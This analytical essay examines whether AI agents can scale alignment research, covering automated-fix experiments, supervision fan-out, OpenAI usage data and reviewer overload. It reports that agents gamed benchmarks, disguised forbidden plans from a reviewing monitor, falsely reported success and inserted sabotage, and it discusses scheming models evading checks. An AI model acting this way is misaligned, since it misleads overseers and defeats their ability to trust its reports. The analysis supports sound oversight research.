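This design mattered a great deal. When Chen and colleagues scored a team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. The same method closed 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where it made the model worse. Results were similar for three teams that each worked on a single jailbreak benchmark, with an average change close to zero on the benchmarks they hadn't seen. A researcher who specified either project with one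 benchmark would have received a high score for methods that did little for safety beyond that benchmark.

Anthropic reports that with the full design, the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The top method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures. The gains also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They mostly held in Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior and a judge model grades the conversation.

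The rule protecting general ability was loose because it rejected a method only if a capability score fell clearly outside statistical noise, which in practice meant a drop of roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, and by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. The agents met the specification, but a developer would probably want a stricter one before using these methods in a product.

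Two larger runs show how much one rule can change the result. For a week, twelve agents tried to fix ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters, while another twelve worked on a model with 72 billion. Chen and colleagues had added a rule against refusing harmless requests. In the smaller model's run, the best submission that obeyed every rule scored 21.61, while the highest score overall, 48.02, came from a model that broke the refusal rule. Without that rule, the headline result would have more than doubled, but the model would have been less useful.

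The team also ran a test closer to production, in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. This result is much more encouraging than the April trial on Sonnet 4. However, the agent had optimized for the same kind of audit that produced these scores, and the audit covered only the ten failures.

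### The comparison with human researchers

The human baseline came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. The $4 covers only the agent's inference. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, and 150 half-hour training runs would add 75 chip-hours, or about $225 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. The total is about $1,200 before scoring and monitoring, so a lab gets about 150 attempts for the price of one human proposal, or eight hours of a researcher's time.

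The contest was uneven in ways that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. People could not revise their ideas after seeing the results, while the agents revised theirs for up to two days. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores, so it is probably too high. If 150 equally good methods had scores with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would overstate the method's true quality by about 8 points. Researchers at frontier labs, with more time and stronger incentives, might also have produced better ideas.

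In Anthropic's chart for deception, agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%, but the 20% is an average over six researchers' ideas. Anthropic also reports that the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal, so most of the difference in the chart comes from comparing the best of many attempts with an average one.

Chen and colleagues separately tested whether human ideas made good starting points. They launched 30 agent runs that each started from one of the human proposals, and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. On jailbreaks, the team also gave five agents five different human ideas. The agents explored more widely at first, but the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods and the final scores were no better.

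This result can be reconciled with April's, when different starting points helped a lot, because the April hints were vague areas to explore and the August proposals were complete methods. April's agents also did badly with specific ideas. The August agents used a newer model and began from a survey of the literature, which may have served the same purpose as the hints. In a small test without internet access, agents with the survey closed 29.4% of the sycophancy gap and agents without it closed 20.7%, although each figure comes from a single run.

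The survey consists largely of other people's ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods used one technique that builds on a 2023 paper. The experiment therefore supports a fairly narrow conclusion, that one more proposal from an experienced researcher doesn't help on a problem with a good literature. It can't show how agents would do on a problem nobody has written about, or whether they need people's guidance in general.

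Chen and colleagues also excluded 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved disguising a forbidden plan from the reviewing model. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three on its leaderboard. The monitor read the agents' reasoning, where they often stated their intentions openly, so it might catch less cheating by agents that tried harder to hide their intentions.

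### How much human work the specifications took

An earlier version of the August report, titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said that an objective benchmark, "not a fallible human", decided whether a fix worked. The later version dropped that phrase, and its title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The change was an improvement because fallible humans had chosen the failures, benchmarks and pass marks.

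Neither team reports how long this took, but the August paper gives enough detail for a rough estimate. Before accepting a benchmark, the researchers manually inspected about 25 of its examples and 25 model responses. Each failure needed three to five benchmarks for scoring and one held-out benchmark, so they inspected about 200 to 300 items per failure. At two to five minutes per item, this would take about 7 to 25 hours per failure, or 70 to 250 hours for all ten.

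The 28 researchers may have spent up to 240 hours on their 30 proposals, about as long as was spent checking benchmarks. The proposals brought no measurable gain as starting points for agents. Checking the benchmarks made the agents' scores worth having.

The estimate excludes time spent on rejected benchmarks, writing rules and grading instructions, and building the software that kept test data away from the agents. More importantly, it excludes the work of creating the benchmarks. MASK, one of the deception benchmarks, has 16 authors, and HarmBench, one of the jailbreak benchmarks, has 12. In April, tuning the human baseline alone took two people seven days, or about 112 hours at eight hours a day, and Wen and colleagues say the tests themselves required "substantial effort".

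These figures give a rough estimate of t, the judging hours per project in the previous section's model. If a project means one alignment failure, t is at least 7 to 25 hours. If it means one attempted method, the same hours cover about 150 attempts, and t falls to between 3 and 10 minutes. Good specifications let agents make far more attempts without much more judging, but each new problem still takes a day or more of careful human work.

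For problems like these, though, a large lab would have judging hours to spare. The hypothetical lab in the previous section had 2,000 judging hours a week, enough to check the benchmarks for 80 to 300 alignment failures. It would run out of existing benchmarks almost immediately, and its researchers would then have to build new ones, which takes much longer than checking somebody else's.

The lab could instead run more agents on the problems it had already specified, but the gains may be small. In the August experiment, the untrained model had a deception score of 7.5 in the Petri audit, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the leaderboard brought this down to 5.4, and the winning method, at 5.7, did no better. For prompt injection, the improvement was 6.2 points by the middle of the leaderboard and only 0.4 points more at the top.

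Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each of these two failures. They suggest that researchers may have already learned all they could from the benchmarks, or that the small models may have been about as safe as they could get. Returns might also have continued at a slow, steady rate that so few data points can't reveal. If the benchmarks were the problem, more agents would have added almost nothing until somebody wrote a better test.

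### How many alignment problems can be specified

The most optimistic answer comes from Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026), which lists several areas where researchers can already measure progress. PGR measures progress in weak-to-strong supervision and unsupervised elicitation (drawing out what a model knows without giving it correct answers). Automated audits measure the alignment of production models. Automated attacks can test AI control, the study of how to contain a model that may be working against its developers. For other areas, Leike suggests that researchers could write a scoring guide, let agents optimize against it, and revise it until it becomes hard to game.

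Leike also counts scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that outperform their supervisors, among the measurable areas, but Chen and colleagues use it as an example of research that is hard to supervise. They probably have different parts of the field in mind. Researchers can calculate a PGR in an experiment with a weak teacher and known correct answers, but a developer overseeing a model that knows more than anyone on its staff has no such answers. Somebody would have to judge whether success in the experiment carried over to the developer's problem, and the April method's failure to help Sonnet 4 shows that it may not.

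Leike reports that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite considerable effort. He also thinks that alignment researchers spend only a small fraction of their time on decisions based on research taste, so automating the rest would still be a large gain. That is a reasonable case for giving agents the crisp work. But once agents have taken over that work, even a small fuzzy fraction can limit the speed of the whole job, as in Amdahl's law.

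Some failures are too new or too rare to have a benchmark. As future research, Chen and colleagues propose tools that would turn a few transcripts of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test, or forecast which failures a new model is likely to have. Such tools would save many hours of judging if they worked.

People also have to choose new benchmarks as models outgrow the existing ones. The August experiment used only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9, so that the model had room to improve. Other failures may appear only after an agent has worked on something for days. If evaluating one attempt takes three days, five agents can make 50 attempts in a month, compared with about 150 in two days in the August experiment.

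Nobody seems to have counted what fraction of alignment research fits this description. Anthropic says it chose weak-to-strong supervision because the problem was unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems are much less neat. Success on neat problems is also a poor predictor of success on the others. *Benchmarking Real Work* argues that benchmarks tend to overstate what models can do because they contain too few fuzzy tasks, which are hard to grade. The series also offers anecdotal evidence that models seem to do worse when people grade the work by hand.

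The sums involved make the shortage of specified problems more pressing. The ten small-model projects in the August experiment would cost about $12,000 in total, at $1,200 each. One percentage point of Anthropic's compute costs about $400 million a year. The week-long runs on larger models are a fairer comparison, since each used twelve agents with eight chips apiece, or about 16,000 chip-hours. Each run would cost roughly $56,000 at the same assumed chip price, including the agents' inference but not the scoring. One percentage point would pay for about 7,000 of these runs a year.

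Experiments on frontier models would use up the money much faster, and a lab could reasonably repeat the same projects on each new model. But raising the safety share by 20 points would still pay for the equivalent of about 140,000 week-long runs a year. To spend that much on crisp work, a lab would need far more expensive experiments or a great many problems that nobody has specified yet.

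## Supervising many agents at once

Once agents have a specification and start work, somebody has to supervise them, which can mean answering an agent's question, noticing that it has picked the wrong data, or stopping an experiment that has plainly failed. Each agent needs this attention only occasionally, so one researcher can supervise several. For more than twenty years, roboticists have studied how many robots one person can supervise.

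### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work usefully while its operator attends to something else. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, used that word for the number of robots one person can operate at once. In its simplest form, the formula is

fan-out = (time the robot works unattended + time it then needs) / time it then needs

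In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005), Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues used the same idea to work out how operators could spend the time that more autonomous robots free up.

If a research agent works for three hours and then needs half an hour of a researcher's time, the fan-out is 3.5 / 0.5, or seven. A researcher who starts at nine and gives each agent half an hour in turn will finish with the seventh at 12:30, just as the first completes its three hours.

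People need time to remember what each agent was doing. If this takes the researcher ten minutes per visit, each visit lasts 40 minutes and the fan-out drops to 5.5. Real agents also don't need help on a fixed schedule. Suppose the three hours and the half hour are only averages, and the actual times vary randomly around them (following an exponential distribution, a common assumption in queueing theory). Sometimes all seven agents are working and the researcher has nothing to do, and sometimes three need help at once. Over a long period, the researcher is busy only 81% of the time, while an average of 1.3 agents are waiting for help. The seven agents get through almost a fifth less work than they would on a fixed schedule.

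The researcher could compensate by running more agents than the formula recommends. With ten, the researcher is busy 96% of the time and the amount of work done rises by 17%, although an average of 3.3 agents are waiting. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* similarly found that the largest team a person could manage was never smaller than the fan-out estimate. Idle agents also waste far less than idle robots, since a language model uses hardly any compute while waiting for a reply. But the researcher has almost no slack, and the formula doesn't account for fatigue over a working day. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a model that is more accurate than the usual ones based on neglect time.

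Better agents can work alone for longer. If an agent ran for twelve hours and still needed only half an hour of a person's time afterward, the fan-out would be 25. But longer runs produce more work to review. Suppose each visit takes 15 minutes for new instructions, plus five minutes for every hour the agent has worked. A three-hour run still needs half an hour, but a twelve-hour run needs 75 minutes, and the fan-out is only 10.6. It can never exceed 13, because review time grows with the length of the run. That limit depends only on how quickly a person can review an hour of an agent's output.

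No supervisor could read everything that many agents write. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that produced 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) per second, whereas an adult reads about five. Six to nine people would have to read nonstop to keep up with one agent that never paused. Research agents would probably need fewer readers because they spend much of their time waiting for experiments, but their supervisors still have to rely on summaries and samples.

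### OpenAI's figures on agent labor

OpenAI has published unusually detailed data on how its researchers use agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday in mid-August. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. The ratio of 5.7 mentioned earlier comes from a November follow-up report. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) give the other November figures.

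| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per human workday | 3.1 (mid-August) | 5.7 (November report) |
| Median agent use per researcher per day, at list prices | $600 (mid-August) | $2,400 (October) |
| The same, at the 90th percentile | $7,000 (mid-August) | $23,000 (October) |
| Two-to-four-hour tasks completed unaided | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Four-to-eight-hour tasks completed unaided | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |

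The hours in the last two rows are estimates of how long a person would need for the task. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* finds a growth rate that fits the spending rows.

A ratio of 5.7 can mean that each researcher has only about two agents running at once, because agents can work through the night and 5.7 eight-hour days is about the same as two agents running for 24 hours. The Rundown AI reports that more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents. Some of those agents may need no attention from a person, because OpenAI's September count of simultaneous agents included subagents, which other agents start.

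OpenAI reported in September that over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks agents had completed successfully in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. The need for help also depended on the kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. People would therefore have to step in on 21% of the monitoring tasks and 75% of the coding tasks. If each intervention took the same time, one person could supervise about three and a half times as many monitoring tasks as coding tasks. Engineers can test whether serving code works, so the low success rate probably reflects how hard the code is to write. Tasks can therefore need a lot of supervision even when success is easy to test.

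These percentages are a rough guide at best. An AI classifier estimated whether each task had succeeded. The September charts also leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably most needed a close look. If 30 of 100 tasks had uncertain outcomes and agents succeeded on half of the other 70, the chart would show 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 35% to 65%. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers may have changed what they delegated between March and October, so they may simply have become better at choosing tasks for agents. The September report also counts interventions without timing them, so a one-line correction counts the same as an afternoon of debugging, even though the two have very different effects on fan-out.

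Runtime also doesn't measure the value of the work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that OpenAI hasn't shown that 3.1 times as much labor produces 3.1 times as much research. Grendel1209 (2026) noticed in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that experiments per researcher had almost leveled off in the November charts, while researchers' use of agents had risen about tenfold since July. A shortage of compute could explain that as easily as a shortage of attention, and the experiments may have become larger. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and about the agents' research judgment. Even so, in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team's headcount to have frontier agents for three months.

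The figures allow a crude estimate of the total burden. In March, agents worked less than one workday for each human workday, and 77% of two-to-four-hour tasks either needed help or failed. By the autumn, agents worked 5.7 workdays for each human workday, and 54% of these tasks needed help or failed. If all tasks resembled these and took agents about as long as before, the number of tasks per researcher that needed help or failed had at least quadrupled since March, even though a smaller share of tasks did.

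### People who run several agents

Running several agents at once is still fairly unusual. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that each week, a little over 10% of the people who use Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, manage three or more agents at once at some point. Many businesses also limit how long their agents run without human intervention. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which run for at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

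Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced users of parallel agents at Microsoft, half of them PhD interns. Eight of them usually ran three sessions at a time. Each person's maximum was generally between three and eight, although one also handed small, isolated problems to 20 sessions in the cloud. They often started extra agents while they waited for the first, and soon had no idle time. One person who ran five or six at a time said "it really becomes like you're doing full-time coding again". People overlooked agents that had stalled or were waiting for an answer, and lost track of which session was doing what.

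Better software makes supervising many agents somewhat easier. Long and colleagues built a tool that helps people divide up work, keeps a log for each agent and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers did matched sets of short coding tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent at their peak, but they didn't feel significantly more in control of the agents or more successful at redirecting them. The tool made it easier to see which agent needed attention, but the developer still had to work out what had gone wrong.

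People are often bad at that second job, even when they try. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw coding agents whose work contained silent defects (errors that cause no visible failure). They ran tests and inspected the output but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defects. They were about equally confident on every task, although they caught far more defects on some than on others. A supervisor with seven agents has to decide which one to check more closely, and confidence is apparently a poor guide. Long and colleagues also cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code.

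Reviewers also get tired. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) cites research in which verification work added to people's stress and fatigue over repeated tasks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", which sets in when agents work faster than people can review. Reviewers who face one approval request after another begin to approve by reflex, and may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work. People may not notice changes in their own habits. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), activity logs showed that context switching rose slightly over time among developers who used AI, by about 6.4 switches a month, and fell among those who didn't. Yet 53% of survey respondents thought AI hadn't affected how often they switched.

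### Losing track of the research

A person who supervises many projects also learns less about each one. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) uses the term "cognitive debt" for the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its software. Programmers form a picture of how code works while they write it, but they can accept an agent's code without forming one. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), which draws on practitioners' accounts, adds that the information an agent had during a session is lost when the session ends.

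This could be a bigger problem in safety research than in ordinary programming. A software team can often get by with a program that works for reasons nobody remembers. But a safety researcher who sees a model behave honestly in an experiment has to know how the agent set the experiment up, because the setup might have caused the honesty. The researcher also needs to know this to decide what to try next.

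Lost understanding also slows supervision. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) summarizes older automation research, which found that people who only monitor a system detect failures later and need time to work out what is happening before they can step in. That time lengthens every visit and probably grows with the number of agents. If each additional agent added two minutes to every visit in the earlier example, the fan-out would fall from 7 to 5.6.

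Most of this evidence comes from software developers with short tasks. The 17 developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) delegated work small enough that they could review the result afterward instead of watching the agent. Long and colleagues do mention one six-week trial in which three research agents ran in parallel, and the users were also overwhelmed by the amount of information. Supervising a week-long alignment project is presumably harder than supervising a bug fix, but hardly anyone has measured it.

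The difficulty of supervising agents depends partly on human limits and partly on how the agents are designed. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers largely judge agents by speed, accuracy and throughput, and treat human oversight as a separate matter. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work but 29.6% of the second's. The same staff could therefore oversee about a third more work from the second system.

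### The hours a safety project needs

Agents are probably reducing supervision faster than any other part of judging hours. Between March and October, the share of OpenAI's tasks that needed help or failed fell by 30% for two-to-four-hour tasks and by 25% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. If each intervention took as long as before, supervision time per task fell by about the same percentages.

The effect on a whole project is smaller. The hypothetical lab from earlier could absorb 200 projects a week at ten judging hours each. If four of those ten hours went to supervision, cutting them by 30% would raise the limit to about 227 projects a week, and eliminating them would raise it to 333. At a 25% safety share, the lab would be running 1,250 projects a week. To absorb them all, it would have to eliminate supervision and also cut the six hours per project it spends on specification and verification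 to 1.6.

Agents can work with almost no supervision when software gives them feedback on their work, as in Anthropic's two experiments (once people had prepared the benchmarks) and in projects where a few people directed dozens of agents to write formal mathematical proofs. Agents can also provide help that used to take colleagues' attention. OpenAI says that several teams held office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them.

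A lab can also add supervisors. EconoTimes reports that the workweeks OpenAI's researchers spent on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September. OpenAI attributed the increase to new hires, transfers from other work and the aftermath of a security incident in July. This growth is much faster than the slow-growth premise implies, though transfers are a one-time gain.

Even so, a large safety share would far exceed what researchers now spend on agents. At $2,400 a day and 250 working days a year, the median OpenAI researcher uses $600,000 of agent labor annually. A 25% share would add $8 billion a year at Anthropic. If half of that went to agents, nearly 7,000 researchers would be needed to use it at OpenAI's median rate, or about 700 at its 90th-percentile rate. The true numbers would be higher because these estimates use list prices, which exceed what the compute costs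 a lab. But median use quadrupled between mid-August and October. After another fourfold increase, about 1,700 researchers could spend the money, each overseeing roughly $2.4 million of agent labor a year.

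## Checking results and combining them into a safety judgment

Agents that need little supervision still hand over results, and somebody has to decide which ones to believe. A reviewer has three things to check:

- reproduction, or whether the agent ran the experiment it describes and got the numbers it reports
- transfer, or whether the result holds elsewhere, such as on a larger model
- interpretation, or what the result shows about alignment

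Suppose an agent reports that a new training method cuts the rate at which a model lies in a test from 30% to 5%. The reviewer could catch an invented result by rerunning the agent's code, but wouldn't discover that the agent had tried forty methods and reported only the luckiest unless it had left a record of the others.

Reproduction therefore depends mostly on good records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate parts of research. It found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds (numbers that fix a program's chance choices) or execution logs that a reviewer needs to repeat a run. A lab can save both automatically for its own agents, so this gap should be easy to close.

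Some agents misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Newer models have replaced both, and impossible tasks are a worst case, but a lab would still be unwise not to check what its agents report.

Checking whether a method transfers depends more on compute than on human judgment. A lab can try the method on five other models and ten other tests of honesty, and a safety share would cover this. People have to choose the models and tests, but they can use the same set to check many results. In Anthropic's April experiment, the agents' best method worked only half as well on code as on math, and one of their ideas made no clear difference to a production model.

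Interpretation is harder to speed up. The drop from 30% to 5% might mean that the model has become more honest, or that it has learned to recognize this kind of test or to tell lies the test doesn't detect. Researchers can design further experiments to separate these explanations, but somebody has to interpret those experiments too. Software can't score the interpretation because nobody has the correct answer. Reviewers also rarely find out whether they were right, so they get little chance to improve with practice.

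If reproducing a result, testing whether it transfers, and interpreting it each took a reviewer two hours, handing the first two checks to agents would let the reviewer handle three times as many results. After that, the lab could go faster only by interpreting results faster. It can reuse some of this work, because a judgment that a benchmark measures honesty well applies to every method that agents test on it. But the lab needs to revisit that judgment once agents have worked hard enough on the benchmark to find its weaknesses.

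### The argument that errors will go unnoticed

In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues built a general argument on this difficulty. They imagine a lab where people and agents together assess whether the next model is safe. The lab combines all the evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the new model is to be scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the lab deploys the model, which then helps to assess its successor.

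The assessment has to be calibrated as well as reassuring. Among models that assessments give a 1% chance of scheming, about 1% should turn out to be schemers. Bowkis and colleagues argue that automated research could instead produce a convincing assessment that is catastrophically wrong. The main premises are:

1. Researchers can measure alignment only through proxies.
2. Training removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the errors that survive are mostly ones that reviewers miss.
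3. Agents make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes.
4. Agents produce so much research that reviewers feel pressure to hurry.
5. A lab can't safely discover its mistakes by deploying the model.

The argument assumes that no agent sabotages the research. It also leaves aside the case where nobody finds a way to align the next model, since the lab would then at least know it had failed. The assumption about sabotage makes the conclusion more worrying, because proving the agents were honest wouldn't solve the problem. Agents that did want to mislead the lab could make matters worse by placing errors where reviewers rarely look.

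The reliance on proxies, explained earlier, is hard to dispute for the most dangerous behavior. Labs do have direct evidence about milder misbehavior, because people use their models every day. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, since the models often state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. The reliance on proxies will matter more if future models stop showing these signs.

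The claim about surviving errors needs more care, because a lower catch rate doesn't necessarily mean more undetected errors. For example, research might contain 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 25%. They catch 77 errors and miss 23. Training then removes nine tenths of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, and reviewers catch about 12 of the 28 that remain. Their catch rate falls from 77% to 44%, but the number of undetected errors also falls, from 23 to about 16.

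Training of this kind could still mislead the lab. Reviewers now find 84% fewer errors, so the lab might conclude that its research has become 84% more reliable, even though undetected errors have fallen by only 31%. Undetected errors would rise if training also taught agents to make weak evidence look strong. Bowkis and colleagues think training on human approval could teach agents to do this on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where approval is a poor guide to correctness. They cite agents overselling incomplete work and writing convincing but false proofs. These cases make a rise in undetected errors plausible, but they don't show how often such errors get past careful reviewers.

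Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent might make an unfamiliar mistake such as saving a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this. But once somebody notices the mistake, a simple program can search every project for it. Copies of one model also tend to repeat each other's mistakes, so finding one could lead to fixes in hundreds of projects.

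Some mistakes would be much harder to search for. Models can sometimes identify an author from subtle features of a text, so an agent's writing style alone might reveal that a conversation was a test. Labs also replace their models often, and each new model may bring new kinds of mistakes, so this premise is strongest just after a lab switches to a new agent. Bowkis and colleagues add the more speculative possibility that future alignment solutions might rest on arguments no human can follow, which would make interpretation impossible for people rather than just slow.

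The last premise concerns how science usually corrects itself. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light traveled through an invisible medium called the aether, but the field gave up the idea after new experiments and Einstein's theory of special relativity. Bowkis and colleagues point out that this process works well where hypotheses are easy to test, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. In alignment, researchers might not find out that a hypothesis is wrong until a disaster happens.

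Labs can still find and correct many smaller mistakes after deployment. If a model flatters its users, they will notice and the lab can retrain it. Monitors and restrictions can also keep some wrong assessments from causing a catastrophe, so a lab can learn from a limited release. That works only while the model is too weak to defeat the restrictions, and a scheming model might behave well until it had a real opportunity to misbehave. The premise is convincing for very capable models but too strong for alignment research as a whole.

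An undetected mistake could also affect later generations of models, because the wrongly approved model would help assess the next one. If each assessment independently had a 5% chance of approving a dangerous model, the chance of at least one such mistake over ten generations would be about 40%.

### When reviewers hurry

The premise about volume is the most directly relevant to a safety share. In the earlier example, a lab had enough staff to judge 200 projects a week but ran 1,250 at a 25% share. Suppose that 40% of the agents' results have a serious flaw and that reviewers never reject a sound result. The lab can review 200 results carefully and catch 90% of the flaws in them, or hurry through all 1,250 and catch 60%.

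| | Careful review | Hurried review |
|---|---|---|
| Results reviewed | 200 | 1,250 |
| Sound results accepted | 120 | 750 |
| Flawed results accepted | 8 | 200 |
| Flawed share of accepted results | 6% | 21% |

Hurried review gives the lab about six times as many sound results as careful review, but it also leads the lab to accept 25 times as many flawed ones. Which is better depends on how much harm an accepted flawed result does. If each sound result adds 1 point and each accepted flawed result subtracts c points, careful review scores 120 − 8c and hurried review scores 750 − 200c. Hurried review is worse once c exceeds about 3.3.

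A flawed result might only waste a week of somebody's time, but one that persuades a lab to trust a dangerous model could easily do hundreds of times as much harm as a typical sound result does good. Increasing the safety share can therefore do more harm than good. The danger is greatest when a conclusion depends on several results. If a safety assessment relies on ten accepted results, chosen at random, the chance that all ten are sound is 52% after careful review and 9% after hurried review.

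The lab could avoid the loss by reviewing 200 results properly and ignoring the rest, and returns would then be flat. But it would have to admit to its regulator that it had left 84% of the required research unread. The example also depends on how much accuracy reviewers lose when they hurry. If they still caught 85% of the flaws, only 9% of the accepted results would be flawed.

### Evidence from overloaded reviewers

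Nobody seems to have measured that loss of accuracy for safety research. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Goddard and colleagues on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking hard enough for reasons to doubt it. Reviewers can have this bias even when they aren't busy. In the sabotage experiment described earlier, more than half of the developers accepted malicious code despite an explicit warning. So more time per result might help less than the invented catch rates suggest.

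Scientific conferences offer a rare measurement of how reliable reviewers are under ordinary conditions. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, gave a sample of papers to two independent committees. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026) report in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* that in each experiment, only around 50% of one committee's accepted papers also won acceptance from the other. The average scores of the two 2014 committees correlated at 0.55. Arbuzov and colleagues fitted a model to these data, with three reviews per paper, and estimated that the scores of two single reviewers would correlate at only 0.29.

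Conference reviewers judge novelty and importance as well as correctness, so they probably disagree more than people who only look for flaws. Still, a lab that assigns one reviewer to each result should expect a good deal of noise even when reviewers aren't rushed. Extra time reduces the noise slowly. In the model, going from three reviews per paper to eight, which increases total reviewing time from six hours to 16, raises the chance of accepting a paper in the top 3% to 10% from 74% to 90%.

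Since then, the reviewing workload has grown much faster than most conferences can comfortably handle. Submissions to NeurIPS more than tripled in five years, reaching 30,709 in 2026. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that the reviews took 184,000 hours, assuming two hours per review. ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, reports that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author who also reviewed for the conference, and that such papers account for much of the recent growth. Research agents are an extreme case because they add results without adding any people to judge them.

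Arbuzov and colleagues propose that reviewers first rank short summaries and then read only the best papers in full. In their simulations, this method accepts 95.5% of papers in the top 3% to 10% for a little over half the hours. A safety lab could use it to find its most promising results, but would have more trouble finding hidden flaws. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that an unsound paper can rank well on its summary, so their design also relies on automated screening and full reviews of the finalists.

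Evidence from one management journal is more encouraging. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studied submissions to *Organization Science*, which rose 42% after the release of ChatGPT. Editors rejected 69.6% of papers with heavily AI-written abstracts without sending them to reviewers, compared with 43.7% of papers with little or no AI writing. Only 3.2% of the first group received an invitation to revise and resubmit, compared with 11.9% of the second.

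Human screening therefore seems to have held up, although Gartenberg and colleagues warn that "the humans are getting tired". They can't say how many bad papers got through, because nobody knows the true quality of each paper. Some of the gap in editors' decisions probably also reflects who uses AI, since it was no longer statistically significant in comparisons of papers by the same author. The heavily AI-written abstracts were also much harder to read, which may have helped editors spot weak work, and editors would lose that clue if an agent wrote clearly.

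Reviewers can also hand the extra work to AI. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (2026) cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews at a major AI conference. At *Organization Science*, Gartenberg and colleagues found that heavily AI-generated reviews focused more on theory and less on data than other reviews did. A safety lab that counted completed reviews might not notice this change, even though problems in the data are often what it most needs to find.

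### What happened to curl

The best parallel to a safety lab may be curl, a free data-transfer program with many billions of installations. Its small team checks reports of security flaws. In 2025 and early 2026, people sent in so many worthless AI-written reports that the team stopped paying rewards for finding flaws on February 1, 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April most reports were of high quality and about 15% to 16% identified a confirmed vulnerability. Reports were also arriving about twice as fast as in 2025.

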